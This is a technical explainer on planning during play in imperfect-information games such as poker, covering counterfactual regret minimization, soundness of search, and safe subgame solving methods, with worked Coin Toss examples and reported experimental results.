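# Planning during play in imperfect-information games: safe subgame solving, continual re-solving and their discontinuities

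## Why hidden information makes planning during play difficult

A game has imperfect information when some player has to choose without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, and rock-paper-scissors is a much smaller one. Chess and Go are games of perfect information. A program for either kind of game can work out a strategy in advance, or it can plan during play by analyzing the current situation just before it acts. Computer scientists call the second approach decision-time planning, or search. Chess programs have relied on it since the 1950s. For games with imperfect information, search methods that carry a guarantee appeared only in the 2010s, and they require techniques that chess programs don't need.

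The main reason to search during play is the size of the games. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the number of distinct situations players can face at about 3 × 10¹⁴ in limit Texas hold'em, where bets come in one fixed size, and at about 6 × 10¹⁶¹ in the no-limit version played at the annual computer poker competition. Researchers solved the limit game in 2015. No machine could store a strategy with an entry for every situation in the no-limit game, so a program has to start from a coarser strategy, and the obvious improvement is to refine it during play. The theory is cleanest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

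### What chess programs take for granted

A chess program using the minimax algorithm lists the possible continuations from the current position and works backwards from their ends. On its own turns it chooses the move with the highest value, and it assumes the opponent will choose the move with the lowest. Because the tree of continuations is far too large to search to the end, the program stops after some number of moves and estimates the value of the position it has reached.

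In a perfect-information game such as chess, the best move in a position does not depend on how the position arose, apart from bookkeeping such as the rule on repeated positions. A winning rook endgame is winning whether the player reached it by playing well or because the opponent blundered. Each position also has a single numerical value, which can stand in for all the play that would follow. A program can therefore ignore earlier moves and solve only the part of the game in front of it, and the solutions it finds at successive moves will fit together into good play for the whole game.

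### Rock-paper-scissors with a heavier pair of scissors

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how both facts stop being true in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever either player picks scissors. The first player chooses, then the second chooses without seeing the first player's choice. The second player's payoffs are the negatives of the first player's, which are:

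| First mover plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A good strategy in these games has to be random, and the usual standard for it is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching strategies if the opponent's does not change. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also has the best worst-case result. It guarantees its player a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent.

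This game treats both players alike, so its value is zero, and an equilibrium strategy must earn at least zero against each of the three replies. Let the first mover play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Reading down the columns of the table gives three conditions:

- against rock: p − 2s ≥ 0
- against paper: 2s − r ≥ 0
- against scissors: 2r − 2p ≥ 0

Together, they give p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p. Because the chain starts and ends with p, all its terms must be equal, so p = r = 2s. The three probabilities add up to one, so the only solution is rock 0.4, paper 0.4, scissors 0.2. By the same argument, the second mover's only equilibrium strategy has the same probabilities.

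Suppose the first mover searches as a chess program would, looking one move ahead and using the equilibrium value of each resulting state. That value is zero after rock, paper or scissors, so the search cannot distinguish the equilibrium mixture of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 from any other. As Brown and colleagues point out, the value of an action may depend on the probability with which the player chooses it. If the first mover always picked scissors, the opponent would learn to play rock, and scissors would be worth less than zero.

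The second mover's case is worse, because the search can go wrong even when the opponent's strategy is known exactly. Suppose the second mover knows that the first plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and solves the rest of the game on that assumption. Rock then earns 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, and scissors earns 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. Every reply, pure or mixed, is therefore a best response, and a solver may correctly return "always rock". But a second mover who always plays rock loses one point a game to a first mover who switches to paper. "Always paper" and "always scissors" are equally correct solutions, and each loses two points a game if the first mover switches to the move that beats it.

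The first mover's payoff against "always rock" depends on their hidden choice: 0 for rock, +1 for paper and −2 for scissors. Weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, these payoffs still average zero, which is why the solver can return "always rock" as a solution. But the solver, in its calculation, holds those weights fixed, while the first mover is free to change them.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) describe two separate difficulties in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Backward dependence means that the value of a decision depends on the strategies that precede it as well as those that follow. For example, playing paper is worth +1 to the second mover if the first always plays rock and −2 if the first always plays scissors, though the second mover sees the same thing in both cases. Non-correspondence means that a correct solution of the remaining game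 need not be part of any equilibrium of the whole game.

Having the players announce their strategies as they go solves the first problem but not the second. The second mover then knows the probabilities and can compute values again, which is enough in a cooperative game because everybody wants the same outcome. In a zero-sum game, however, the first mover has already committed and can no longer punish a poor reply, so the second mover loses nothing by choosing one. Sokota and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy can be as exploitable as any strategy in the original game. The poker programs Libratus and DeepStack deal with this by offering the opponent a payoff for declining to enter the subgame. ReBeL stops its solver at a random iteration, and a later line of work adds a small penalty that leaves each subgame only one solution.

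### The vocabulary, in three-card poker

Kuhn poker, a game from 1950, is big enough to show everything these methods compute with, while rock-paper-scissors is too small. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check too, which ends the hand, or bet, and then the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

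Suppose the first player has bet and the second holds the queen, so the first player's card is the jack or the king. A history is the complete record of cards and actions. The two histories that fit what the second player knows form an *information set*, which is the set of all histories that one player cannot tell apart. An onlooker who sees no cards knows only that the first player has bet, which is compatible with all six ways of dealing two cards from three. Those six histories form a *public state*, which is the set of all histories that share the same publicly observed events.

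If the first player always bets the king, never bets the queen, and bluffs with the jack one time in three, then in the public state after a bet this player's *range* is 1/3 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 1 for the king. A range gives, for each private hand, the probability that a player following their strategy with that hand would have taken the actions that led to this state, so its entries need not add up to one. The second player has not acted yet, so their range is 1 for every card. Multiplying the two ranges by the chance of each deal and rescaling gives the probability of every possible deal: 1/8 for jack against queen, 1/8 for jack against king, 3/8 for king against jack and 3/8 for king against queen. The public state together with this distribution is a *public belief state*, assuming both players know the strategies used to compute it.

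Brown and colleagues illustrate that last condition with a card game in which two players each get one of 52 cards, but only a referee may look at them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each card they might hold. The referee looks at the player's actual card and draws an action using the probabilities announced for it. Everyone can then update the odds on every card by Bayes' rule, so the 104 card probabilities are common knowledge. The game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, but no player has private information. However, a single "action" now consists of 156 probabilities.

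A *subgame* is the rest of the game from a public state onward. A position is enough to define one in chess, but the public state is not enough in poker, because expected payoffs also depend on how likely the various hidden cards are. A poker subgame therefore needs a probability distribution over the hidden cards, which amounts to adding an opening move in which chance deals them with the right probabilities. The best action can change with this distribution even when the player's own card, the pot and the bet stay the same. When the second player holds the queen and the first player just described bets, the bettor has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4. Calling wins or loses two chips and earns −1 on average, the same as folding. If the first player bluffed half the time with the jack, calling would earn −2/3 on average and folding would be a mistake. If the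 first player never bluffed, calling would lose two chips, so folding would be better.

Solvers usually work with a *counterfactual value*, which is a player's expected value at an information set, weighted as if that player had tried to reach it. For player i at information set I, it is

v(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h), summed over the histories h in I,

where uᵢ(h) is the player's expected payoff from h onward and π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability of h counting only chance and the opponent. For the second player's queen facing a bet, the weight is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 for the history with the jack and 1/6 for the one with the king. Calling therefore has counterfactual value 2/18 − 6/18 = −2/9, and folding has the same. The player's own probabilities stay out so that the value makes sense even where the player's strategy never goes. The first player above never bets a queen, but there is still a fact about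 what betting it would be worth, and a solver needs that fact to discover whether avoiding the bet is a mistake.

*Exploitability* measures how much more a strategy loses against a best-responding opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the doubled game, "always rock" has exploitability 1 and the equilibrium strategy has 0. Some papers, such as *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019), average the figure over the two seats, so numbers from different papers are not always directly comparable. Because exploitability measures only the worst case, it can hide large differences in playing strength. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move.

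A *blueprint* is the full-game strategy, usually approximate, that search starts from. In Kuhn poker it would be a list of twelve probabilities, one for each information set. In Texas hold'em, a program typically gets its blueprint by solving a simplified game that merges similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most of these programs use some version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) for solving, both before and during play. The solver plays against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for each action, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action than by doing what it did. The solver then sets its next strategy by regret matching, which drops actions with negative totals and plays each remaining action with probability proportional to its regret. If no total is positive, the solver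 chooses uniformly at random among all actions.

In the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, suppose both players start by playing each action with probability one third. Rock then earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3, paper earns −1/3 and scissors earns 0. The mixture itself earns 0, so each action's regret equals its payoff. Only rock has positive regret, so both players play rock every time on the next iteration.

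Against constant rock, paper would have earned 1 and scissors −2. That brings the totals to 1/3 for rock, 2/3 for paper and −2 for scissors, so the third strategy plays rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds. The fourth always plays paper, and the fifth plays scissors again, with probability 2/5. Each strategy shifts toward actions that would have done well against the one before it. Stopping the solver after four iterations and playing its latest strategy would lose two points a game to anyone who plays scissors. But the average of the first four strategies plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, and loses at most a quarter of a point a game to any opponent.

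The players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium because their regret per iteration shrinks. A fixed action's average payoff over T iterations equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. So if a player's regret per iteration is small, no fixed action would do much better against that average strategy than the player did on average. Adding the two players' regrets shows that their average strategies form an equilibrium up to an error of (R₁ + R₂)/T, where R₁ and R₂ are the total regrets. Regret matching keeps total regret below a constant multiple of √T, so the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. This argument doesn't show that the last strategy in the sequence converges, and it may keep cycling.

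For games with many decisions, CFR runs a separate regret matcher at every information set and computes the regrets from counterfactual values. A theorem bounds a player's regret over the whole game by the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so CFR can minimize each one independently. When CFR averages the strategies across iterations, it weights each iteration's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player would have reached that set on that iteration.

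### What it means for search to be sound

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, and a program that searches during play does not obviously have one. It computes an answer only for the situations that come up, and that answer may depend on randomness or on work reused from earlier games. In *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) therefore judge such a program over a series of matches against an opponent who may know the algorithm and adapt to all its earlier play. The program is ε-sound if, for any number of matches and any opponent, its expected average payoff is at least what it would have got from some fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium.

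Šustr and colleagues show that querying the program in every situation, recording its answers and computing the exploitability of the resulting table can give a misleading result. Their example is a game called coordinated matching pennies. The first player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then determines which of two situations the second player is in, and the second player also picks heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. The second player cannot be exploited if the probabilities of picking heads in the two situations add up to one, for example by picking heads in one and tails in the other, or by choosing with even odds in both.

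The toy program PlayCache plays heads in whichever room it visits first and tails in the other, and keeps those choices from then on. Querying it in both rooms, in either order, produces a table of choices that is an exact equilibrium strategy. But PlayCache always plays heads in the first match, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win it.

PlayCache loses only once, but a program can keep losing even when each of its decisions matches some equilibrium. For example, it might always play heads in the first room, as one equilibrium strategy does, and toss a fair coin in the second, as another does. It then plays heads three times in four overall, so a first player who always picks heads gains an average of half a point per match indefinitely. Šustr and colleagues call this decision-by-decision agreement local consistency. It does not guarantee soundness in games with hidden information,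 but it does in games of perfect information if the equilibria are also optimal in every subgame, which is why a chess program can solve each position afresh.

Online Outcome Sampling, a search method from 2015, runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game and directs extra samples to the player's current information set. Its designers presented it as guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium with enough search time. Each run does converge, but runs aimed at different information sets can converge to different equilibria, and the strategy assembled from them may not be an equilibrium. In coordinated matching pennies, Šustr and colleagues found that the individual runs had an exploitability of about 0.001, while the strategy the method actually played had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations. This result refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how much the method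 would lose in ordinary use, because they set the starting regrets to push the runs towards different equilibria.

A stronger requirement is that all decisions over a series of matches agree with a single equilibrium, which need not be fixed in advance. PlayCache meets this requirement. The average payoff of any program that does so approaches the value of the game. Beyond ε, the shortfall is at most the number of the player's information sets times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, divided by the number of matches. A game the size of poker has so many information sets that this bound is too loose to be useful.

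A program is fully sound if its decisions agree with a single equilibrium fixed before play begins, even one that nobody has written down. It then plays exactly as if it were looking up its moves in a table, so the exploitability of that table is the right measure of its play. Šustr and colleagues place Libratus, DeepStack and ReBeL in this class. Searching soundly with hidden information thus means recovering pieces of the same strategy one situation at a time, although each search covers only the current subgame.

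## Safe subgame solving with opt-out values

A program can improve on its blueprint by solving the current subgame in finer detail. *Unsafe subgame solving* does this by assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. *Safe subgame solving* doesn't make that assumption, and it guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the difference with a small game called Coin Toss. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 0.5 points if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails. Otherwise Player 1 plays on, and Player 2 either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. Player 1 gains one point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right. Forfeiting gives Player 1 a point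 however the coin landed, so it is never better for Player 2 than guessing. Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of Player 1's.

Suppose Player 2 guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t, and forfeits the rest of the time. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2h to Player 1 with heads and 1 − 2t with tails. Player 1 takes the better option for each coin, and so wins on average

W = ½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2h) + ½ · max(−0.5, 1 − 2t).

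Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three-quarters of the time, which brings W down to zero. Player 1 can always secure zero by selling every coin, so Player 2 can do no better, and W is exactly Player 2's exploitability. (Brown and Sandholm give this mix correctly when they introduce the game but print it the wrong way round in a later section. Guessing heads three times in four would let Player 1 win 0.5.)

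If selling instead earned 0.5 with tails and lost 0.5 with heads, Player 2's best strategy would be to guess heads three-quarters of the time. The guessing game itself would be the same, so nobody can solve it without knowing what Player 1 could have earned elsewhere.

Brown and Sandholm start from a deliberately poor blueprint in which Player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Against this Player 2 strategy, playing on is worth 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails, so Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, which wins 0.5 on average.

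An unsafe solver assumes that Player 1's range is the one in the blueprint. There, Player 1 plays on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails, so heads is 60% likely once Player 1 has played on. The only solution is then for Player 2 to guess heads every time. Player 1 can respond by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, which wins 0.75 on average, so the new strategy is 50% more exploitable than the one it replaced.

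### The gadget game

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) introduced the first safe method in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. They add a choice at the start of the subgame that lets the opponent decline to enter it. In Coin Toss, with Player 2 as the searching player and Player 1 as the opponent, the resulting gadget game works as follows.

1. For each information set the opponent could be in at the start of the subgame, the program records how much the opponent could earn there by playing as well as possible against the blueprint. These are the *opt-out values*. In Coin Toss they are 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails.
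2. Chance deals the starting histories in proportion to the probability that chance and the searching player would bring them about. The opponent's own range plays no part, so heads and tails are equally likely in Coin Toss, not 60 to 40.
3. The opponent looks at their private information and either takes the opt-out value, which ends the game, or enters the subgame, which then continues as in the real game.
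4. The program solves this game and keeps only the searching player's strategy. It discards the opponent's.

In the gadget game, the opponent can always collect the opt-out value. The searching player can hold them to exactly that amount by playing the blueprint, because the opt-out values are what the blueprint concedes. An equilibrium strategy has to do at least as well as the blueprint here, so it can't leave any information set where entering pays more than opting out. Coin Toss makes this concrete. Player 1's payoff in the gadget game is

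½ · max(0, 1 − 2h) + ½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2t),

which cannot fall below 0.25, and it equals 0.25 exactly when h is at least ½ and t is at least ¼. Guessing heads every time has t = 0, so it is not a solution. It would let Player 1 enter with tails and win a full point.

Burch and colleagues then prove that a new subgame strategy is safe if, at every information set at the start of the subgame, it lets the opponent earn no more than a best response to the blueprint could earn there. Playing the new strategy in the subgame and the blueprint elsewhere is then no more exploitable than playing the blueprint throughout. The proof works backwards through the game, as one does when computing a best response. The opponent's best-response values stay the same at information sets that can't lead to the subgame, and by assumption they are no higher at the start of the subgame. Further up the tree, each value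 is either the highest of the values below it, where the opponent chooses, or a weighted sum of them with unchanged weights. In both cases, the value can't rise if none of the values below it have risen, so the opponent's value at the start of the game can't rise either.

Real programs solve the gadget game only approximately, and their opt-out values come from approximate equilibria. Burch and colleagues show that exploitability then rises by at most (n − 1)ε_S + ε_R, where ε_S is the maximum error in the blueprint's values, ε_R is the maximum error in the gadget game's solution, and n is the number of possible opponent information sets at the start of the subgame.

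This basic method is called *re-solving*, and the Coin Toss conditions show its weakness. Any strategy with h at least ½ and t at least ¼ is a solution, and Player 1's winnings against these strategies range from 0.25 to 0.5. The blueprint is one of these solutions, so a solver may return it unchanged, including the pointless forfeits.

### CFR-D and the original purpose of re-solving

Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory, so recovering the blueprint was good enough for them. Their algorithm, CFR-D, divides a game into a trunk, which contains the early play, and many subgames. On each iteration, it solves every subgame for the ranges produced by both players' current trunk strategies. It then uses the resulting values to update the regrets in the trunk and discards the subgame solutions. At the end, it keeps only the average strategy for the trunk and the average counterfactual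 values at the start of each subgame. This is the information needed to build a gadget game, so the program can rebuild any subgame strategy when play reaches that subgame.

A game with S states, cut halfway, then needs memory proportional to √S. Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could handle two-player limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, whereas storing a complete strategy takes over 200 terabytes. But CFR-D takes longer to run. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations in the trunk, and each of those requires solving subgames, which also takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, for a total on the order of 1/ε⁴. They considered this too slow for limit hold'em at the time, and the 2015 solution of that game did not use decomposition.

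Burch and colleagues tested re-solving in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They took an almost exact equilibrium, deleted its second-round strategy and rebuilt it from the stored values. With safe re-solving, exploitability kept falling towards zero as the solver ran more iterations. With an unsafe method that started from the same first-round strategy, exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand.

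Another experiment tested re-solving as a way to improve a bad strategy. The blueprint came from a simplified Leduc in which players could not tell certain cards apart, and it was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while the unsafe method was still at 0.39 after 6,250. In direct play against the original blueprint, however, the unsafe method did slightly better, by about 0.004 chips per hand. This is expected, because the unsafe method assumes that the opponent plays the blueprint, which was true in that match.

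### Max-margin solving

The improvement in Leduc was a by-product, because the gadget game does not reward the searching player for pushing the opponent below the opt-out values. *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that does reward this. It defines the *margin* at each of the opponent's starting information sets as the opt-out value minus what the opponent can earn against the new strategy. Re-solving only requires that no margin is negative, while max-margin solving makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

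The max-margin gadget game subtracts the opt-out value from every payoff that follows each starting information set, so the blueprint scores zero at each of these sets. The opponent chooses which set to start in and has no opt-out action. An opponent who plays well will choose the set with the smallest margin, which forces the searching player to raise that margin.

In Coin Toss, the margin is 2h − 1 with heads and 2t − 0.5 with tails. Forfeiting lowers at least one margin for no gain, so h and t add up to one. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at h = 5/8 and t = 3/8, where both are 0.25. Player 1 then wins 0.375 on average, down from 0.5 under the blueprint.

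The guarantee also becomes stronger. If the opponent's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame through some information set, exploitability falls by at least the margin there times the probability that chance and the searching player lead to it. In Coin Toss, Player 1's best response enters the subgame with tails, where the margin is 0.25, and the coin lands tails with probability 0.5. The guaranteed reduction is therefore 0.125, which equals the full drop from 0.5 to 0.375.

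Schmid reports a test of these methods in full no-limit hold'em. The blueprint was an improved version of Nyx, which came second in the 2014 computer poker competition, and the researchers refined about 2,000 subgames at the start of the last betting round. On a scale where a big blind is 100 chips, the average margin was 101.49 with max-margin solving, 8.79 with re-solving and −518.5 with unsafe solving. The game is too large to measure exploitability exactly, so these figures don't show how much an opponent could have won overall. A large negative margin only means that the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

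### Gifts

In Coin Toss, max-margin solving rules out guessing heads and tails equally often, a strategy that would hold Player 1 to 0.25 and that re-solving might have returned. It does so because it lowers the value of playing on with heads from 0 to −0.25. This gains nothing, because Player 1 can sell heads for 0.5 and would never play on with it.

Brown and Sandholm's *Reach subgame solving* takes such alternatives into account. Against the blueprint, Player 1 gets 0 by playing on with heads but would get 0.5 by selling. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a *gift*. Player 2 can let the value of playing on with heads rise by up to 0.5, since Player 1 would still have no reason to prefer it to selling. Reach solving therefore raises the opt-out value by the gifts along the path. In Coin Toss, the opt-out value for heads rises from 0 to 0.5, while the value for tails stays at 0.5 because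 playing on was already the best choice with tails. The margins become 2h − 0.5 and 2t − 0.5, max-margin solving picks h = t = ½, and Player 1 wins 0.25.

If selling led to further play instead of an immediate payment, the gift might not exist, because the program would also apply subgame solving there and might cut the value of selling heads from 0.5 to 0.25. The program can't check this without solving the other subgame too. To get the strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm count only the alternatives that end the game at once, because later solving can't change their payoffs. The result of 0.25 depends on the sale being final. Otherwise the gift would count as zero and the outcome would match that of plain max-margin solving.

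The program must also avoid using the same gift in full in more than one subgame. Suppose that after Player 1 plays on, a public coin flip sends the players to one of two identical guessing games, and that the blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both. If the program changed its strategy in only one game, it could safely let Player 1's value with heads rise to 1 there, because playing on would be worth 1 in that game and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5, which is no better than selling. But the program would make the same change in whichever game it reached, so playing on with heads would be worth 1 in both. Limiting the rise to 0.5 in each game prevents this.

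### Estimated equilibrium values

Even with gifts, the opt-out values describe what an opponent could win from a flawed blueprint. In Coin Toss, Player 1 gets 0.5 by playing on with tails against the blueprint, but −0.5 against the best strategy. If the program knew the equilibrium values and used them as the opt-out values, Player 2 would have to guess heads at least a quarter of the time and tails at least three-quarters of the time. Only the optimal strategy satisfies both conditions.

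| Method | Opt-out value with heads, tails | Player 2 guesses heads, tails | Player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | ½, ¼ (forfeits ¼) | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | – | 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | 0, 0.5 | at least ½, at least ¼ | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Max-margin | 0, 0.5 | ⅝, ⅜ | 0.375 |
| Reach-max-margin | 0.5, 0.5 | ½, ½ | 0.25 |
| Exact equilibrium values | 0.5, −0.5 | ¼, ¾ | 0 |

Computing exact equilibrium values would normally require solving the game, but estimates can be accurate even when they come from a weak strategy. Brown and Sandholm tested this on no-limit flop hold'em, a version of Texas hold'em that stops after the second betting round. They solved a simplified version 0.02% as large as the full game. A best response could beat the resulting strategies by 112 mbb per hand in one seat and 21 in the other, but the estimated value of the game was 35 mbb per hand, close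 to the true value of about 37.

Their theorem compares the strategy from max-margin solving with an ideal one, the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only inside the subgames. If every estimated opt-out value is within Δ of what the ideal strategy would concede, the solved strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable. The ideal strategy concedes at most Δ more than each estimate, so its smallest margin is at least −Δ. The solver maximizes the smallest margin, so its strategy also concedes at most Δ more than each estimate. Each estimate is at most Δ above what the ideal strategy concedes, so the solved strategy concedes at most 2Δ more than the ideal one at the start of each subgame. Taking maxima and weighted averages further up the tree can't enlarge that difference. The proof covers games in which players see each other's actions, as in poker.

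In Coin Toss, suppose the estimate for tails is −0.3 instead of −0.5. Max-margin solving then has Player 2 guess heads with probability 0.3, and Player 1 wins 0.05 on average, well within the bound of 0.4.

The program gives up the guarantee that its new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Bad estimates can make the new strategy more exploitable, but the increase is bounded if the errors in the estimates are bounded.

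All of these methods also treat the opt-out value as a strict limit, even when it is only an estimate. Brown and Sandholm describe an opponent with two possible information sets whose estimated values are 1 and 10. One strategy lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99, while another raises the first to 1.01 but lowers the second to 0. A safe method chooses the first strategy, though anyone who thought the estimates could be off by more than 0.01 would choose the second. Their remedy, *distributional* opt-out values, is to draw each value at random from a distribution around its estimate and show the draw to the opponent but not to the searching player. The more uncertain the estimate, the less it matters whether a strategy gives the opponent slightly more or slightly less than that estimate.

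### Measurements in flop and turn hold'em

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in poker games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Besides flop hold'em, they used turn hold'em, which has a third betting round. Their blueprints came from simplified games that merged similar hands into groups called buckets. The flop has 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence, which they reduced to 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. For the turn, they reduced 55,190,538 to 200, 2,000 or 20,000. More buckets give a finer blueprint. They then solved subgames without grouping hands, starting as soon as the flop or turn cards were dealt. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand for turn hold'em and the larger of two flop games.

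| Method | Flop, 200 | Flop, 2,000 | Flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 2,000 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.41 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.59 | 38.22 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 85.95 | 79.34 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.11 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.89 | 19.50 | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach-max-margin | 134.0 | 72.22 | 18.80 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
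| Reach-max-margin, gifts not split | 130.3 | 66.79 | 16.41 | 333.4 | 229.4 | 175.5 |
| Re-solving with estimates | 52.62 | 41.93 | 30.09 | 120.6 | 89.43 | 76.44 |
| Estimates, distributional | 49.56 | 38.98 | 10.54 | 119.4 | 87.83 | 74.35 |
| Reach, estimates, distributional | 49.33 | 38.52 | 9.840 | 116.8 | 85.80 | 72.59 |
| Same, gifts not split | 49.13 | 37.22 | 8.777 | 113.3 | 83.24 | 70.68 |

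Unsafe solving usually does much better than its theory suggests, but it can fail badly. In five of the six columns, it beats every method that guarantees a result no worse than the blueprint. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, however, its exploitability jumps to 396.8, almost ten times that of the blueprint. This happened with the best of the three flop blueprints, so a good blueprint doesn't prevent such failures. In the smaller flop game, unsafe solving had the lowest exploitability of all the methods with both 2,000 and 30,000 buckets. The figures for 30,000 buckets are ten times larger in Brown and Sandholm's conference version than in their later one, but the ranking is the same. Nobody can compute exploitability in a game as large as full no-limit hold'em, so a user there would have no direct way to tell whether unsafe solving had worked or failed.

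Splitting gifts safely removes most of their benefit. There are 1,755 strategically different flops, and each gets only a small share of a gift, whether or not it can use that share. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tried multiplying the gifts by 1,755, which weakens the guarantee but lowered exploitability in every column. In one flop game, however, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, and a factor of 100,000 did worse than using no gifts.

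Estimated values helped most, except in the flop game with 30,000 buckets, where they did worse than plain re-solving. The blueprint in that game was good enough that errors in the estimates mattered more. Making the values distributional cut exploitability there from 30.09 to 10.54. Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in 2017, used these techniques repeatedly during each hand.

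### Which equilibrium of the gadget game?

Brown and Sandholm's 2Δ theorem is about max-margin solving, which has stronger guarantees than the older re-solving gadget, but they found that the re-solving gadget worked far better in practice with estimated values. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) offer an explanation in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. Gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria, all with the same value in the gadget game. These equilibria can differ widely in exploitability when the program uses them in the full game, and standard solvers return whichever one they happen to reach.

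In the gadget game, the opponent may never enter a situation if opting out is at least as good. An equilibrium then places almost no constraints on what the searching player does after an entry, which is why forfeiting remains possible in Coin Toss. In the real game, a sensible opponent may well reach that situation. Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent to make each opening choice with at least a tiny probability, and take the limit as that probability goes to zero. They call the result a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*. The relative sizes of the tiny probabilities form a *prior*, and the searching player has to respond well to an opponent who enters in those proportions. This refinement needs to perturb only the added opening choices, whereas similar refinements long used in game theory usually perturb every decision in the game, which makes them numerically unstable.

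The change to CFR is small. At the opening choices, the solver plays the opponent's usual regret-matching strategy with weight 1 − ε and the prior with weight ε. Each iteration takes about as long as before, but the solver may need more iterations.

For the prior, Kubíček and colleagues propose the opponent's range in the blueprint. An unsafe solver relies on the same information, but the refinement uses it only to choose among strategies that are already safe, so its safety doesn't depend on the prior. In Coin Toss, the re-solving conditions were h ≥ ½ and t ≥ ¼, and the blueprint's range makes heads more likely. The refined solution is therefore to guess heads as often as the conditions allow, with h = ¾ and t = ¼. Player 2 no longer forfeits, and does better than before against a Player 1 who follows the blueprint. But the worst case is still 0.5, because the refinement is only as informative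 as the prior, and this prior favors heads. A prior that favored tails would select h = t = ½ and reduce the worst case to 0.25.

The same reasoning shows how max-margin solving can do worse than re-solving. It lets the opponent start wherever the improvement over the blueprint is smallest, so the blueprint's mistakes determine which part of the subgame it focuses on. Kubíček and colleagues construct a game in which max-margin solving excludes every optimal strategy, although re-solving allows one. The same happens in Coin Toss with gifts. Re-solving requires only that h and t are both at least ¼, which includes the optimal ¼ and ¾, whereas max-margin solving allows only ½ and ½.

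Kubíček and colleagues measured the effect in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and a small game of liar's dice. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from successive stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They then solved every subgame at a fixed point in the game, with no prior, a uniform prior or the blueprint prior, and computed the exploitability of the combined strategy.

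Adding a prior never made the results worse and often made them better, in some cases cutting exploitability by more than half. The gains were larger for re-solving than for max-margin solving. In Leduc, max-margin solving often beat re-solving when neither used a prior, but re-solving did better when both used one. Unsafe solving again performed well with poor blueprints and deteriorated as the blueprints improved. Re-solving with the blueprint prior was about as good as unsafe solving at its best, and it kept its safety guarantee.

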